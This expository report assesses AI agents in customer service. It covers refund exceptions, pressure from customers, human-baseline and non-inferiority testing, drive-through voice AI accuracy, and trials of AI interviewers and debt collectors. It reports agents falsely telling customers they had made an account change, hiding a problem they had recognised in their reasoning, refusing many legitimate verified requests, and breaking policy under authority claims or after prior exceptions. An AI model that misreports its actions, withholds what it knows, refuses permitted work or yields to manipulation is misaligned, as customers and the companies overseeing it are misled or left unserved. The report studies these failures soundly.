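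GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best of the seven models tested, with overall scores of about 3.4 to 3.7 depending on the industry. GPT-4o mini scored 2.3 to 2.6, and in retail it lost almost half of its customers before reaching a resolution. The models consistently scored higher on outcome than on treatment or process. Generosity did not explain which models did well. DeepSeek slightly outscored GPT-5 while offering 15% less goodwill, and Qwen3-32B offered 40% more than DeepSeek but ranked below both.

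Much of the trouble came from agents offering money before they knew what had happened. In 92% of the conversations examined, Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening reply, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the relevant facts. DeepSeek made an offer by its second reply in 79%. When Ng and colleagues gave the agents the full story at the start, all three justice scores rose.

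This helps to explain why clear-cut complaints scored higher than unresolved ones. Complaints about hazardous products averaged 3.80 and those about receiving the wrong product 3.50, while pests in a hotel room averaged 2.60 and failures to follow up on baggage 2.50. If a shop has sent the wrong lamp, the customer's first message is almost enough to decide the remedy. A guest kept awake by noise needs more than a $40 credit, because someone has to find out where the noise is coming from, whether it will continue and whether another room is free. The agents in the simulation also had little means of investigating, because they lacked each company's full policies and internal systems. Some of the gap may close when agents have access to these.

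No human agents took the test, so a score of 3.7 could be better or worse than an ordinary complaints team would achieve. The scores are mainly useful for comparing AI agents and ways of improving them. A written complaints procedure apparently improved the agents' judgement, raising GPT-5's average from 3.45 to 3.92 and DeepSeek's from 3.50 to 3.90. Examples of past cases helped less, and adding them to the procedure cancelled much of the procedure's benefit.

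Sometimes the sensible response is to help the customer within the rules rather than make an exception. In a case from *EIBench* (2026), a simulated customer demands a full refund 35 days after buying something under a 14-day policy, and threatens to leave bad reviews. One model repeated the policy at every turn, which made the customer angrier. After further training, the same model asked what was really wrong and offered a remedy within the policy, which the customer accepted.

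### Customers who push back

Ng and colleagues found that highly aggressive customers could get agents to concede too much. Borkakoty and colleagues found a similar but very small effect, with anxious and outgoing customers doing slightly better and agreeable ones slightly worse. Agents instructed to adopt a "very helpful" persona denied fewer returns than those instructed to be "direct".

Customers can also mislead an agent by accident. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers in an existing test a confident but wrong idea about how to solve their problem, such as upgrading to business class. The customers were supposed to drop the idea if the agent objected, but Claude Opus 4.8's score still fell from 89% to 79%, GPT 5.5's from 89% to 69% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 91% to 67%. A general warning about misguided suggestions cut the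 relative drop for Gemini 3.7 Flash from 26.5% to 7.3%, but the relative drop for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash was still 20% with the warning.

The Gemini models recognised the problem in their written reasoning in about 92% of conversations, but in 23% to 34% of those they never told the customer. In one case, an agent correctly refused a customer compensation for a completed flight, then transferred the call to a person after the customer asked, "Are you calling me a liar?" Giving in to a demand for a transfer is poor evidence of whether an agent can tell when one is warranted, which is a separate problem.

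Agents resisted deliberate pressure better when information in the company's own system determined whether to grant a request. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers asked to change the email address on an account, which the policy allowed only after a system message confirmed their identity. Customers without confirmation claimed authority, said that others agreed with them, cited a source or kept asking. Five of the seven models, including GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, never made the change for these customers in 960 conversations each, and they still served at least 98% of verified customers. Of the two weaker models, Ministral 3B broke the policy in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke it, but refused half of the verified customers and falsely told another fifth that it had made the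 change.

This is a good result for account security, but few exceptions are so easy to check. Often only the customer knows when a shirt tore. A record also helps only if the agent gives it more weight than what the person says. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) notes that the newest models give in to users less than earlier ones. It also describes an agent that assessed sales leads and accepted a salesperson's claims in nearly every case where company records contradicted them.

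### Why one setting cannot fix both failures

A company that finds its AI agent too harsh can loosen the instructions, and one that finds it too generous can tighten them. Basta and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, to show why this often exchanges one failure for the other. They asked the same seven models factual questions and then had a user dispute the answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Let *H* be the share of right users to whom the model concedes, and *F* the share of wrong ones. Then

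d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The value d′ measures how well the model distinguishes right users from wrong ones. The value *c* measures its general reluctance to concede.

The same arithmetic applies to refunds. Suppose 1,000 customers ask the online shop to waive a charge, and half of them deserve it. A lenient agent approves 90% of the deserving requests and 40% of the undeserving ones, which makes 50 harsh refusals and 200 wrongful concessions. Its d′ is about 1.5, close to the lower end of the GPT-6 models' range on the factual questions. The shop then tightens the instructions until the agent approves only 10% of the undeserving requests. If d′ stays the same, the agent approves only 60% of the deserving ones, which makes 200 harsh refusals and 50 wrongful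 concessions.

Something like this happened when Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only in response to an argument or fact that survived re-examination. The instruction cut Llama 3.3's rate of conceding to wrong users who claimed authority from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate for right users making the same claim from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also conceded less to both groups, and its d′ did not improve. The disputes were about facts, and the researchers did not test the instruction on the account-change task.

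A company can reduce both failures at once only by raising d′, most obviously by giving the agent better information. An agent that can see from the order record that the shop cancelled the shelves doesn't need to judge whether the caller sounds honest. Training may help too, since the fine-tuned models in the exceptions study became more responsive to the size of a breach. But the shirt scenario stated as fact that the shirt arrived damaged, so the study provides little evidence about how those models would treat a customer who had torn it at home.

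How reluctant the agent should be then depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Wrongly giving a stranger control of an account may be far more expensive than wrongly waiving £6.95, so the same agent needs different limits for different actions. DiSorbo and colleagues also accept that rigidity may be preferable where an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many other people.

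### One exception or a million

A call-centre worker who takes 33 calls a day handles roughly 7,000 a year. If 1% of callers tell a story that gets the £6.95 charge waived, that worker gives away about £490 a year. An AI agent that takes a million calls and responds to the same story in the same way gives away £69,500, and more if somebody posts the story online and other callers use it.

Making a justified exception can also make an agent more likely to make an unjustified one later. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave 13 small open-weight models queues of ten requests to delete files, remove software packages or issue refunds. In the refund queues, one refund exceeded the approval limit and had no manager's approval, so the model should have withheld it. In half of the queues, an earlier refund also exceeded the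 limit but had approval. After correctly granting a permitted exception, every model granted the forbidden request more often, though for some the increase was too small to rule out chance. Across the three tasks, the violation rate rose from about 5% to 53% in Nemotron-3.5, the worst affected, and from zero to 1% in Qwen3.8-27B.

The models seemed to repeat their earlier action without checking whether the new case also had approval. Stating each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, and further training almost eliminated the violations. Starting afresh with each customer would avoid much of this, but not when one customer makes several requests or the agent keeps a memory of past cases. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes such memory failures among its risks, such as an agent turning a few small refunds into a policy of approving every small claim without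 investigation. An agent can also become too strict, automatically declining some refunds for anyone who has returned more than 15% of their orders.

Customers can also try again. If an agent wrongly grants a request with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At 5% per attempt, a customer who tries 14 times is more likely than not to succeed. People already ring back hoping to reach a kinder worker, but they have to queue each time, and the second worker may read the first one's notes. An AI agent should at least have the notes from a customer's earlier attempts.

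Before letting an AI agent make an exception, a company has to ask what would happen if every customer in the same position got one. The case of the missing shelves passes this test easily. The order record shows who cancelled the goods, customers cannot fake it, and the shop pays only when it was at fault. Someone should therefore correct the decision tree so that the case no longer needs an exception. Waiving charges for anyone who sounds upset fails the test because it rewards anger.

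One harder case is the exceptions study's airline scenario, in which a customer with an unchangeable ticket wants to fly home early to say goodbye to a father who is entering a hospice. A worker can change the flight, and most other passengers will never hear of it. But an AI agent that does so for everyone who tells the same story has in effect changed the fare rules, so the airline has to decide in advance what proof to ask for, or have a person take those calls.

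## Should AI be judged against the script, the worker or the whole service?

The tests of exceptions compared language models with survey participants or with each other. None compared an AI agent with the call-centre worker whose job it might take, so a company can't use them to judge whether the agent is ready. To do that, the company needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of the people, or of the whole human service, that the AI would replace. It also needs a deployment threshold, which is the measured performance the AI must reach before it may do the work. The threshold may equal the baseline, exceed it or fall slightly short of it. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether the same AI passes or fails.

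### Following the script as well as a worker does

Under the easiest standard to apply, the AI need only follow the script as reliably as a worker does. The employer has decided what service to provide and written it down, and a reviewer can check a transcript against the script without guessing what a good worker would have done. In debt collection, the law requires part of the script. Some employers also make their staff use the script word for word, and it seems odd to reject an AI for not departing from it when those staff aren't allowed to either.

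But employers write scripts for people, so they leave out what any person would know. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) describes internet videos of Taco Bell's voice AI taking orders that no human would accept, such as one for 18,000 cups of water. The AI arguably followed its script, since the customer had named an item and a quantity. Nobody had written a rule against selling that much water because no worker had needed one. So although employers have good reason to reject an AI that fails to follow the script, following it is only weak evidence that the AI is ready to deploy.

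### Right more often and still worse

Simple arithmetic shows how much the script can leave out. Suppose a debt collector runs a phone line on which most people call to arrange payments. A mistake in one of these ordinary calls costs the caller about $10, perhaps as a late fee. One call in 50 falls outside the script, for example because the caller does not owe the debt. If nobody notices, that caller loses $2,000. The average loss per call is

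loss = (1 − s)(1 − a)c₁ + s(1 − x)c₂.

Here *s* is the share of calls outside the script, *a* is accuracy on calls inside it, *x* is the share of outside calls that the service identifies and handles properly, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two kinds of failure. With *s* at 2%, a worker and an AI might compare as follows.

| | Accuracy inside the script (*a*) | Outside calls noticed and handled (*x*) | Loss from ordinary calls | Loss from outside calls | Total loss per call |
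|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 92% | 60% | $0.78 | $16.00 | $16.78 |
| AI | 99% | 50% | $0.10 | $20.00 | $20.10 |

In 1,000 calls, the worker makes about 86 mistakes and the AI makes 20. The AI still does more harm, because ten of its mistakes are expensive, compared with eight of the worker's. To break even, it would have to handle about 58% of the calls outside the script correctly. Improving its accuracy on scripted calls would hardly help, since even a perfect score there would leave the loss at $20 a call.

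All the inputs are invented, and the result depends on them. The AI would do less harm than the worker if outside calls made up less than about 0.35% of the total, or if missing one cost less than about $343. An accuracy score is therefore not much use to a company without estimates of *s* and c₂, which are the numbers it is least likely to have. The worker who records a delivery charge as a system error makes an outside call look like an ordinary one.

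The formula also leaves out wages and the time staff lose when an AI passes them calls it could have finished. The AI in the example costs callers $3.31 more per call than the worker does. If it saves the company more than that per call, the AI has the lower total cost, but the company keeps the saving and a few callers bear the loss. That may be a reason to compensate those callers, and it is certainly a reason not to let the saving offset their losses in a safety test.

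### The average worker

Matching the average worker is a more serious standard, and the best argument for it is practical. Customers are now served by workers who have bad days and gaps in their training. If an AI does at least as well on everything that matters to customers, insisting on perfection leaves them with worse service than they could have had.

Average worker performance is a poor standard for judging AI when workers differ as much as the clinicians who reviewed 111 calls. A company that replaces its staff with an AI that matches their average improves on its weaker workers but loses its better ones, and it could perhaps have achieved that improvement by training people.

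The average also depends on which calls it includes. Suppose workers get 98% of easy calls and 78% of hard ones right, and 70% of calls are easy. Their average is 92%. An AI that receives only easy calls and gets 95% of them right will appear to beat the workers, even though they get 98% of those calls right. This mistake is easy to make because companies usually automate the easy calls first. A fair comparison uses the same kind of call at the same time of day, preferably with calls assigned at random to the AI or a worker.

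### The whole service

A worker rarely acts alone. The handler whose patient refused an ambulance called over a supervisor, and the customer with the missing shelves could go to a complaints team. Comparing an AI with the worker alone ignores this help, so a better baseline is the whole human service, including the cases it escalates and the mistakes it later corrects.

In the debt example, *x* depends on whether the worker or AI identifies a call as unusual and whether the call then reaches a person who can settle it. Suppose workers identify 75% of the outside calls and the specialists behind them settle 80% of those they receive, which gives the worker's 60%. With the same specialists, the AI gets its 50% by identifying 62.5% of the calls, and it would have to identify about 73% to break even. If the company also cut the specialist team so that it could settle only 60% of the cases it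 received, the AI would have to identify 97%. A test of the software alone would miss this difference, because the software might be identical in both cases.

This baseline can also favour an AI. One that often fails to understand people may still be safe if it quickly hands them to somebody who does. Conversely, a small fault becomes serious when customers have no way round it. In *Who's taking your fast food order?*, Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor who studies restaurants, told Sataua (2026) about ringing a pizzeria to order one pizza, half pepperoni and half cheese. The AI assistant kept insisting that Susskind wanted two pizzas. Susskind could not easily reach a person, and eventually went to the restaurant instead.

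A whole-service score can be high even when the software is poor, because staff repair its mistakes. A company should therefore also count the time staff spend on those repairs. The whole service is still the right baseline for ordinary quality, because customers care whether their problem was solved and seldom mind which part of the company solved it.

### When the alternative is a queue

Defenders of early deployment reasonably reply that people also come to harm while they wait. A careful worker can't help a caller who hangs up after waiting 40 minutes, and at night there may be no worker at all.

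To include callers who give up in the debt example, suppose that giving up costs a caller as much as getting a wrong answer. An unanswered call then costs $49.80 on average, because 98% of callers lose $10 and 2% lose $2,000. If the AI answers everyone immediately, its average loss of $20.10 is lower than the human service's once more than about 10% of callers give up on the human service. Where no human service exists, the AI reduces the loss by more than half.

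A wrong answer can be worse than none. A caller who reaches nobody may ask a charity or a lawyer, but one whom the AI wrongly tells to pay may stop looking for help. If about three-quarters of callers with unusual cases would otherwise find help elsewhere, callers as a group are better off with no service than with this AI.

The employer largely decides how long the queue is. A company could leave vacancies unfilled for a year, measure the resulting wait and then show that its AI is an improvement. The comparison would be accurate, but the company would have caused the wait itself. A queue should count in the AI's favour only when staff are truly unavailable. Otherwise, the baseline should be a human service with enough people to answer the phone. The company should also consider using the AI only for callers who would otherwise give up, which brings most of the benefit without replacing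 anybody.

### Beating the workers by a margin

It is reasonable to require an AI to beat the whole human service by a margin, rather than just match it in a test, before it replaces people. A matching result may be luck, and an AI can repeat one error in every similar case. The change is also hard to reverse once the staff have gone, since new recruits take months to become proficient.

Waiting for a larger advantage also costs callers money. If the AI in the debt example learned to handle 60% of outside calls, as the worker does, it would reduce the loss by about 69 cents a call, so waiting would cost callers about $690,000 over a million calls. The extra margin is therefore easiest to justify when the company is about to dismiss workers. It makes less sense for a trial in which they keep their jobs and can quickly take the calls back.

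### What the drive-through figures measure

In 2022 McDonald's was testing voice ordering at 24 restaurants in Illinois and wanted more than 95% accuracy before using it widely. BTIG, a financial firm, estimated that the system's accuracy was in the low 80s, according to Restaurant Dive.

That target was apparently well above what human staff were achieving. Every year Intouch Insight, a market research company, sends people posing as customers to drive-throughs across the United States. Its *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) shows that these shoppers received an accurate order only 85% of the time in 2022. This figure is not quite comparable with the target, because Intouch checks the food customers receive and so includes mistakes by the kitchen. If staff took 95% of orders correctly and the kitchen then filled 94% of those correctly, about 89% of customers would get what they asked for. An AI that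 took only 90% of orders correctly would reduce that to about 85%, but it would look like an improvement if its 90% were compared with the 89% for the whole service.

In 2025 Intouch's shoppers made 120 visits to restaurants with voice AI, at three chains. They received an accurate order on 83% of them, compared with 87% in the main study of 13 chains. The standard formula for a 95% interval gives

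83% ± 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 120),

or about 76% to 90%. Even allowing for the much larger main study, the true gap could be anything from the AI restaurants being 11 points worse to their being 3 points better. The main study also covered different chains, so the 87% is not the right human baseline for those three.

The 2025 results also suggest that the whole service, including staff, was more accurate than the AI alone. Orders were accurate 81% of the time when the AI took the whole order and 95% of the time when an employee took over partway through. Employees mostly stepped in because the AI could not handle a special request, answer a question or deal with an unavailable item, so they were presumably taking the harder orders. However, employees took over only about 25 orders, so the difference may be partly luck.

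A year later the result had reversed. Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) reports 90.8% accuracy at AI locations of Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, and 89.3% across all 13 chains. An overview of the same research, *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026), says that the AI locations were also more accurate than staff at the same three chains, which are a much better baseline than all 13. But with 120 AI visits and 495 in the comparison group, a lead of less than about six points could easily be chance. In an earlier Intouch Insight study, accuracy was 95% when shoppers believed that an AI had taken the order. The figure has therefore gone from 95% to 83% to 91%, but none of these samples is large enough to establish a trend.

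The 90.8% also seems to include the 28 visits on which the AI took none of the order. It corresponds to 109 accurate orders out of 120 visits, but the AI took at least part of the order on only 92 of those visits and finished 77 orders alone. The figure is therefore a better measure of restaurants that have the technology than of the technology itself.

Companies often report the containment rate, the share of orders the AI finishes without staff. In June 2026, McDonald's was running its new ArchIQ system, whose order-taker is nicknamed Archy, at five American restaurants. ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) quotes a franchise owner as saying that "90% of orders" had been "completed without human escalations". *McDonald's bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover* (Durbin, 2026) reports that in September the company put Archy's accuracy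 at 90%, which is a different measure. One of Intouch's shoppers wanted chili with a combo meal, and an AI order-taker added fries as well and charged for both. An order like that can count as finished without staff even though it is wrong.

McDonald's plans to begin its wider American rollout in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). If accuracy is measured as it was in 2022, the company is going ahead with a system that misses its old target by about five percentage points. It may have changed its measure, or decided that 95% was more than customers needed. Either could be sensible, but a threshold does not protect anyone if the company can change it after seeing the results.

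Other chains' figures are similarly ambiguous. QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026) reports that Bojangles has voice AI at nearly 500 restaurants and claims a "98% success rate", which could mean correct orders or just completed ones. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the burger chain's AI takes 1.1 million orders a month, and that the orders needing help from the crew have fallen by half since January. This is an improvement if the AI now understands more customers, but a restaurant could get the same result by telling its crew to stop intervening, and Intouch's 2025 figures suggest that accuracy would then fall.

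Even finished orders are hard to count. The same PYMNTS article cites QSR Magazine's finding that AI completed 40% of orders without an employee at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. Intouch counted 77 such orders at those chains, or 64% of all visits and 84% of those in which the AI took part. The two may have defined employee help differently. Results also differ between chains. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* cites another Intouch study, from 2025, in which employees stepped in on 3% of visits at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. (The article reads like promotion for Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles.) Taco Bell has expanded anyway and now uses voice AI in 38 states, according to *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026).

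McDonald's is also adding scales to help check orders at the end of the service. Durbin reports that 10,000 of its restaurants use them, and the company wants them in 20,000 by 2028. A scale can catch a missing burger whether a person or the AI took the order. But if it compares the bag with the order on the system, it will not catch an order that the AI misheard, because the bag and the record will match. Reading the order back to the customer can catch that mistake. Intouch found spoken or on-screen confirmation on 85.3% of visits in 2026.

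The time AI saves does little to justify a lower standard. Visits to AI locations in 2026 took an average of 5 minutes and 14 seconds, one second less than visits to the same chains in the main study. Some customers may not mind waiting. Chick-fil-A was the slowest of the 13 chains, at just over seven minutes, yet 98% of its shoppers were satisfied. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, intends to keep people taking orders because the company values hospitality, which accuracy scores don't measure.

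### Showing that an AI is no worse

A small test often finds "no significant difference" between an AI and the workers, which can mean that they are equally good or only that the test was too small to tell them apart. In Intouch's 2025 result, the four-point gap was not statistically significant, but the true gap could have been as large as 11 points.

Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests for this problem, and a call centre can do the same. Before the test, the company chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall against the human baseline it would accept. It then randomly assigns contacts to the AI or the human service and calculates a confidence interval for the difference between them. The AI passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. It does not pass if the test is inconclusive, so the company has a reason to run a large test.

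Suppose that 43% of a company's customers contact it again about the same problem, and that the company would accept an increase of two percentage points. The number of contacts needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²,

where *p* is the repeat-contact rate and δ is the margin. The 1.96 limits to 2.5% the chance of passing an AI that is exactly two points worse. The 1.28 gives an AI that is just as good as the workers a 90% chance of passing. With *p* at 0.43 and δ at 0.02, each group needs about 12,900 contacts. A margin of one point would require four times as many.

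If drive-through accuracy is 87% and the test uses the same two-point margin, each group needs about 5,900 orders, almost 50 times as many as Intouch's shoppers placed at AI locations. Voice AI at Checkers & Rally's takes that many orders in a few hours. Checking them is harder, because somebody has to compare the food in the bag with what the customer asked for.

The calculation does not determine how large the margin should be. A margin of two percentage points allows 20,000 more people per million contacts to come back with an unsolved problem. A company that accepts this should be able to name what those customers get in return, such as an answer at three in the morning. A generous margin also makes it easy to pass a poor system, so someone outside the team that built the system should choose the margin.

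The company must then decide which contacts to count in the AI's group. A call that the AI starts and passes to a person belongs there, because escalation is part of the service being tested. The company should exclude calls that staff answered because the AI was switched off, or at least report them separately, because including them makes the groups look more alike. In Intouch's 2026 visits, the AI took no part in 28 of 120 contacts. At that rate, an AI that was five points worse than staff would appear less than four points worse.

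The human baseline can also disappear. Suppose a company replaces its AI every few months and compares each version only with the last. If each version can be up to two points worse and still pass, then after five versions the AI could be ten points worse than the staff it replaced. Continuing to send a small random share of contacts to human staff would prevent this and keep some people in practice.

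### A separate limit for serious harm

An average can hide a rare disaster among thousands of small improvements. The loss formula is supposed to prevent this by giving the disaster a large cost, but it works only if that cost is right. In the debt example, a manager would approve the AI if they priced a missed case at $300 but reject it if they priced one at $2,000. No price for a death is likely to satisfy everybody.

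The alternative is to set a separate limit for each severity of harm and require the AI to meet every one. A restaurant might accept a wrong side dish in one order out of 20, but allow far fewer mistakes about a customer's nut allergy. Getting more side dishes right would then not make up for missing an allergy. A combined score for the 111 calls that were triaged twice, by contrast, could favour either the clinicians or the non-clinicians, depending on how it weighted false alarms against missed emergencies.

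A strict limit can also keep out an AI that would do less harm overall, and the human service may not meet the limit either. A company that demands no more than one serious failure in 10,000 calls from an AI should measure the same rate for its own staff. If theirs is one in 2,000, waiting for the AI to reach the limit is dangerous too. The limit is still worth having, but the company would then have a strong reason to use the AI alongside its staff until the AI meets it.

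Showing that an AI meets such a limit takes a lot of evidence. If the true rate of a harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A company that has seen no serious failure in 300 calls can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 calls without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 calls with no other failure.

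A good system can fail this test by bad luck. Even if its true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, it would have about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 calls. The company should therefore decide beforehand how far it will extend the test after a failure. Otherwise it may be tempted to dismiss the failure as a fluke and restart the count.

Somebody also has to check that the cases are in fact clean. Thirty thousand calls without a complaint would not be enough, because a caller who pays a debt they do not owe may never learn of the mistake. The mix of calls matters too, since 30,000 requests for account balances would reveal little about callers in danger. If only one caller in 1,000 is in danger, 30,000 calls will include about 30 of them, and a perfect record on those 30 rules out only a failure rate above roughly 10%.

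Staged calls are a cheaper way to find out how an AI treats unusual cases. To estimate *x* to within four percentage points, the debt collector needs about 600 calls from outside the script. At one in 50, it would have to review 30,000 real calls to find them. It could instead write 600 such cases and have actors put them to both the AI and the staff, without risking a real caller's money. Staged calls would not show how often each problem occurs, and their authors would probably miss the strangest ones. (It's hard to imagine anybody at Taco Bell writing a test about 18,000 cups of water.)

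## How well does AI do when it takes over frontline conversations?

Few companies have randomly assigned contacts to AI or staff and let outsiders publish the results. In two large phone call experiments that came close to this, AI voice agents got better results than recruiters when interviewing job applicants, but worse results than human callers when collecting overdue debts.

### Interviewing applicants for call-centre jobs

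PSG Global Solutions hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Its recruiters interview each applicant for 10 to 20 minutes, often by phone. They follow a scripted guide of up to 14 topics, such as commuting, shift work and previous jobs, but have a fair amount of discretion in choosing follow-up questions.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 67,056 eligible applications the company received between March and June 2025. Applicants were randomly assigned to an AI voice agent (40,103), a human recruiter (13,557), or a choice between the two (13,396). The AI used the same guide as the human recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants who completed the interview then took a language and reasoning test. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

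| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

For every 1,000 applications, AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still in the job a month later. The 95% interval for the difference in offers runs from about 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, so on this measure the AI would pass a non-inferiority test with any margin. When Jabarian and Henkel asked the recruiters to predict the results, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality.

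Staying for a month is only limited evidence that someone was a good hire, but in a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

The AI achieved this even though applicants refused to go on talking to an AI in 5% of its interviews and the system failed in another 7%. Applicants found the AI less natural than human recruiters, but were about as likely to recommend the company afterwards. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI, perhaps because it could interview them straight away. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person.

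### Was it consistency?

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to what they call "controlled variance". When dozens of recruiters each interview in their own way, two applicants may look different only because one recruiter asked about shift work and the other forgot. Whoever makes the hiring decision can't easily tell whether a difference comes from the applicants or the interviewers. The AI raises the same topics with everyone but adapts its follow-up questions, so more of the difference between two transcripts comes from the applicants.

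The transcripts fit this explanation. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian said that the AI returned to unfinished questions and did not drift. This consistency is an advantage of replacing many workers with one system, and it might also have helped the patients whose urgency rating depended on which 111 clinician took their case.

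But the recruiters also cut short about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant did not meet some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI did this in about 7%. That must explain some of the gap in topics. Stopping early may be a sensible use of a recruiter's time, or it may lose applicants who would have accepted a long commute. The higher rate of job starts after AI interviews may mean that recruiters sometimes stopped too soon, much like the hiring managers who overruled their test.

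The experiment also changed who judged the interview. Recruiters in the human group assessed interviews they had conducted themselves, but in the AI group they assessed conversations they had not taken part in. Any benefit from having someone other than the interviewer assess the interview therefore counts as a benefit of AI. A further group, with one recruiter interviewing and another deciding, would have separated the two effects. The AI's speed may also have contributed to the results, because these applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once and may take the first job they are offered. Speed is an advantage of the AI, but it is separate from how well the AI conducts a conversation.

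Recruiters treated the AI's interviews more cautiously than their own, giving less weight to the interview and more to the language test. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, they also took about twice as long to review them. The AI asked the questions, but people still made the decisions. The call centre equivalent would be an AI finding out that the shop had cancelled the shelves, then leaving a worker to decide whether to refund the £6.95. The experiment is therefore good evidence for automating the questions, but it provides almost none for automating the refund decision.

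(The recruitment firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there.)

### Calling people who owe money

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese online lender that uses both people and AI to call borrowers who miss a payment. The lender introduced its AI callers in 2018, and the versions in the study made their calls mainly in 2021 and 2022, before the current kind of language model. The software recognised speech and sorted each reply into one of seven categories, including a promise to pay, a request for more time and a claim to owe nothing. It then answered from a script in a plainly synthetic voice.

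These AI callers could do little with a case outside the script. If a borrower denied owing a debt, the software asked them to think back to what they had borrowed. If it could not classify the reply, for instance because the borrower was shouting, it referred them to customer service and ended the call.

Choi and colleagues measured how much of each late payment the lender recovered, in present value. They discounted money that arrived later, at 24% a year, because the lender could have lent it to somebody else in the meantime:

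V = (1/D) × Σ Pₜ / (1 + r)^(t − 2).

*D* is the amount overdue on the second day, when calls begin, and *Pₜ* is what the borrower pays on day *t*. The daily discount rate, *r*, is about 0.066%, so a yuan paid a month late counts for about 2% less. A gap of nine percentage points means the AI recovered nine yuan less for every 100 overdue.

The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with AI callers permanently and moved larger ones to human callers by the sixth day. Borrowers who owe 299 yuan hardly differ from those who owe 301, so a sudden jump in repayment at 300 yuan probably comes from the change of caller. In this comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, the AI's shortfall in repayment reached nine points after about a month and was still around five after a year.

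In a randomised experiment, the lender each month took a random tenth of the larger debts whose borrowers had fallen behind for a second time. People called half of the borrowers throughout. AI called the other half from the second to the fifth day, and people took over on the sixth. By the fifth day, the AI group trailed the group called only by people by 12 points. The gap shrank to two points by day ten and 0.8 by day 30, then hardly moved for the rest of the year.

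A gap of 0.8 points is small, about 1% of what the lender recovered, but it is strange that nearly a year of human calls did not close it. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment. When a human made the first call but was inexperienced or called on a weekend, repayments dipped and then recovered, mostly within days. Choi and colleagues suspect that calls from an AI are uniquely damaging, but they point out that even the weaker human callers were much better than the software, so a person as bad at the job as the AI might have done the same lasting harm.

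### Promises and pressure

Borrowers were about as likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI as on a human caller. But the first conversation with the AI lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 for a person, and was 21 percentage points less likely to produce a promise to pay. Borrowers who promised a person they would pay were also 20 percentage points more likely to have done so by the end of the day than those who promised the AI. One plausible reason is that people feel little shame in breaking their word to a machine. Another is that the AI, with seven categories of reply, could not discuss a borrower's circumstances for long enough to get a promise the borrower meant to keep.

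Human callers did better partly because they were more persistent, calling each borrower 29% more often than the AI did on the first day. Judging by differences among the human callers, though, the AI's longer waits between calls explain less than two points of that day's nine-point gap.

Human callers also applied more pressure. When borrowers registered, they had to name emergency contacts, usually parents or colleagues. Early in the study, human callers were much more likely than the AI to have called these contacts by the fourth day. From April 2022, the lender stopped all such calls before the fifth day, and the AI's four-day shortfall fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. The software had also improved by then, which may account for part of the change. Under the lender's measure, money obtained by calling a borrower's mother counts as a success, but a borrower could reasonably call it worse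 service. The AI's lower collections therefore do not mean that it treated people worse.

A better AI did not necessarily help the lender much either. The largest upgrade, in autumn 2021, raised recoveries over the first five days by three points. Human callers then recovered three points less on the sixth day, because the remaining borrowers were harder to persuade, so the total hardly changed. After deducting callers' wages, the lender still did better with human callers than with AI, except on smaller debts, where the two did about equally well.

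### Willing applicants and unwilling borrowers

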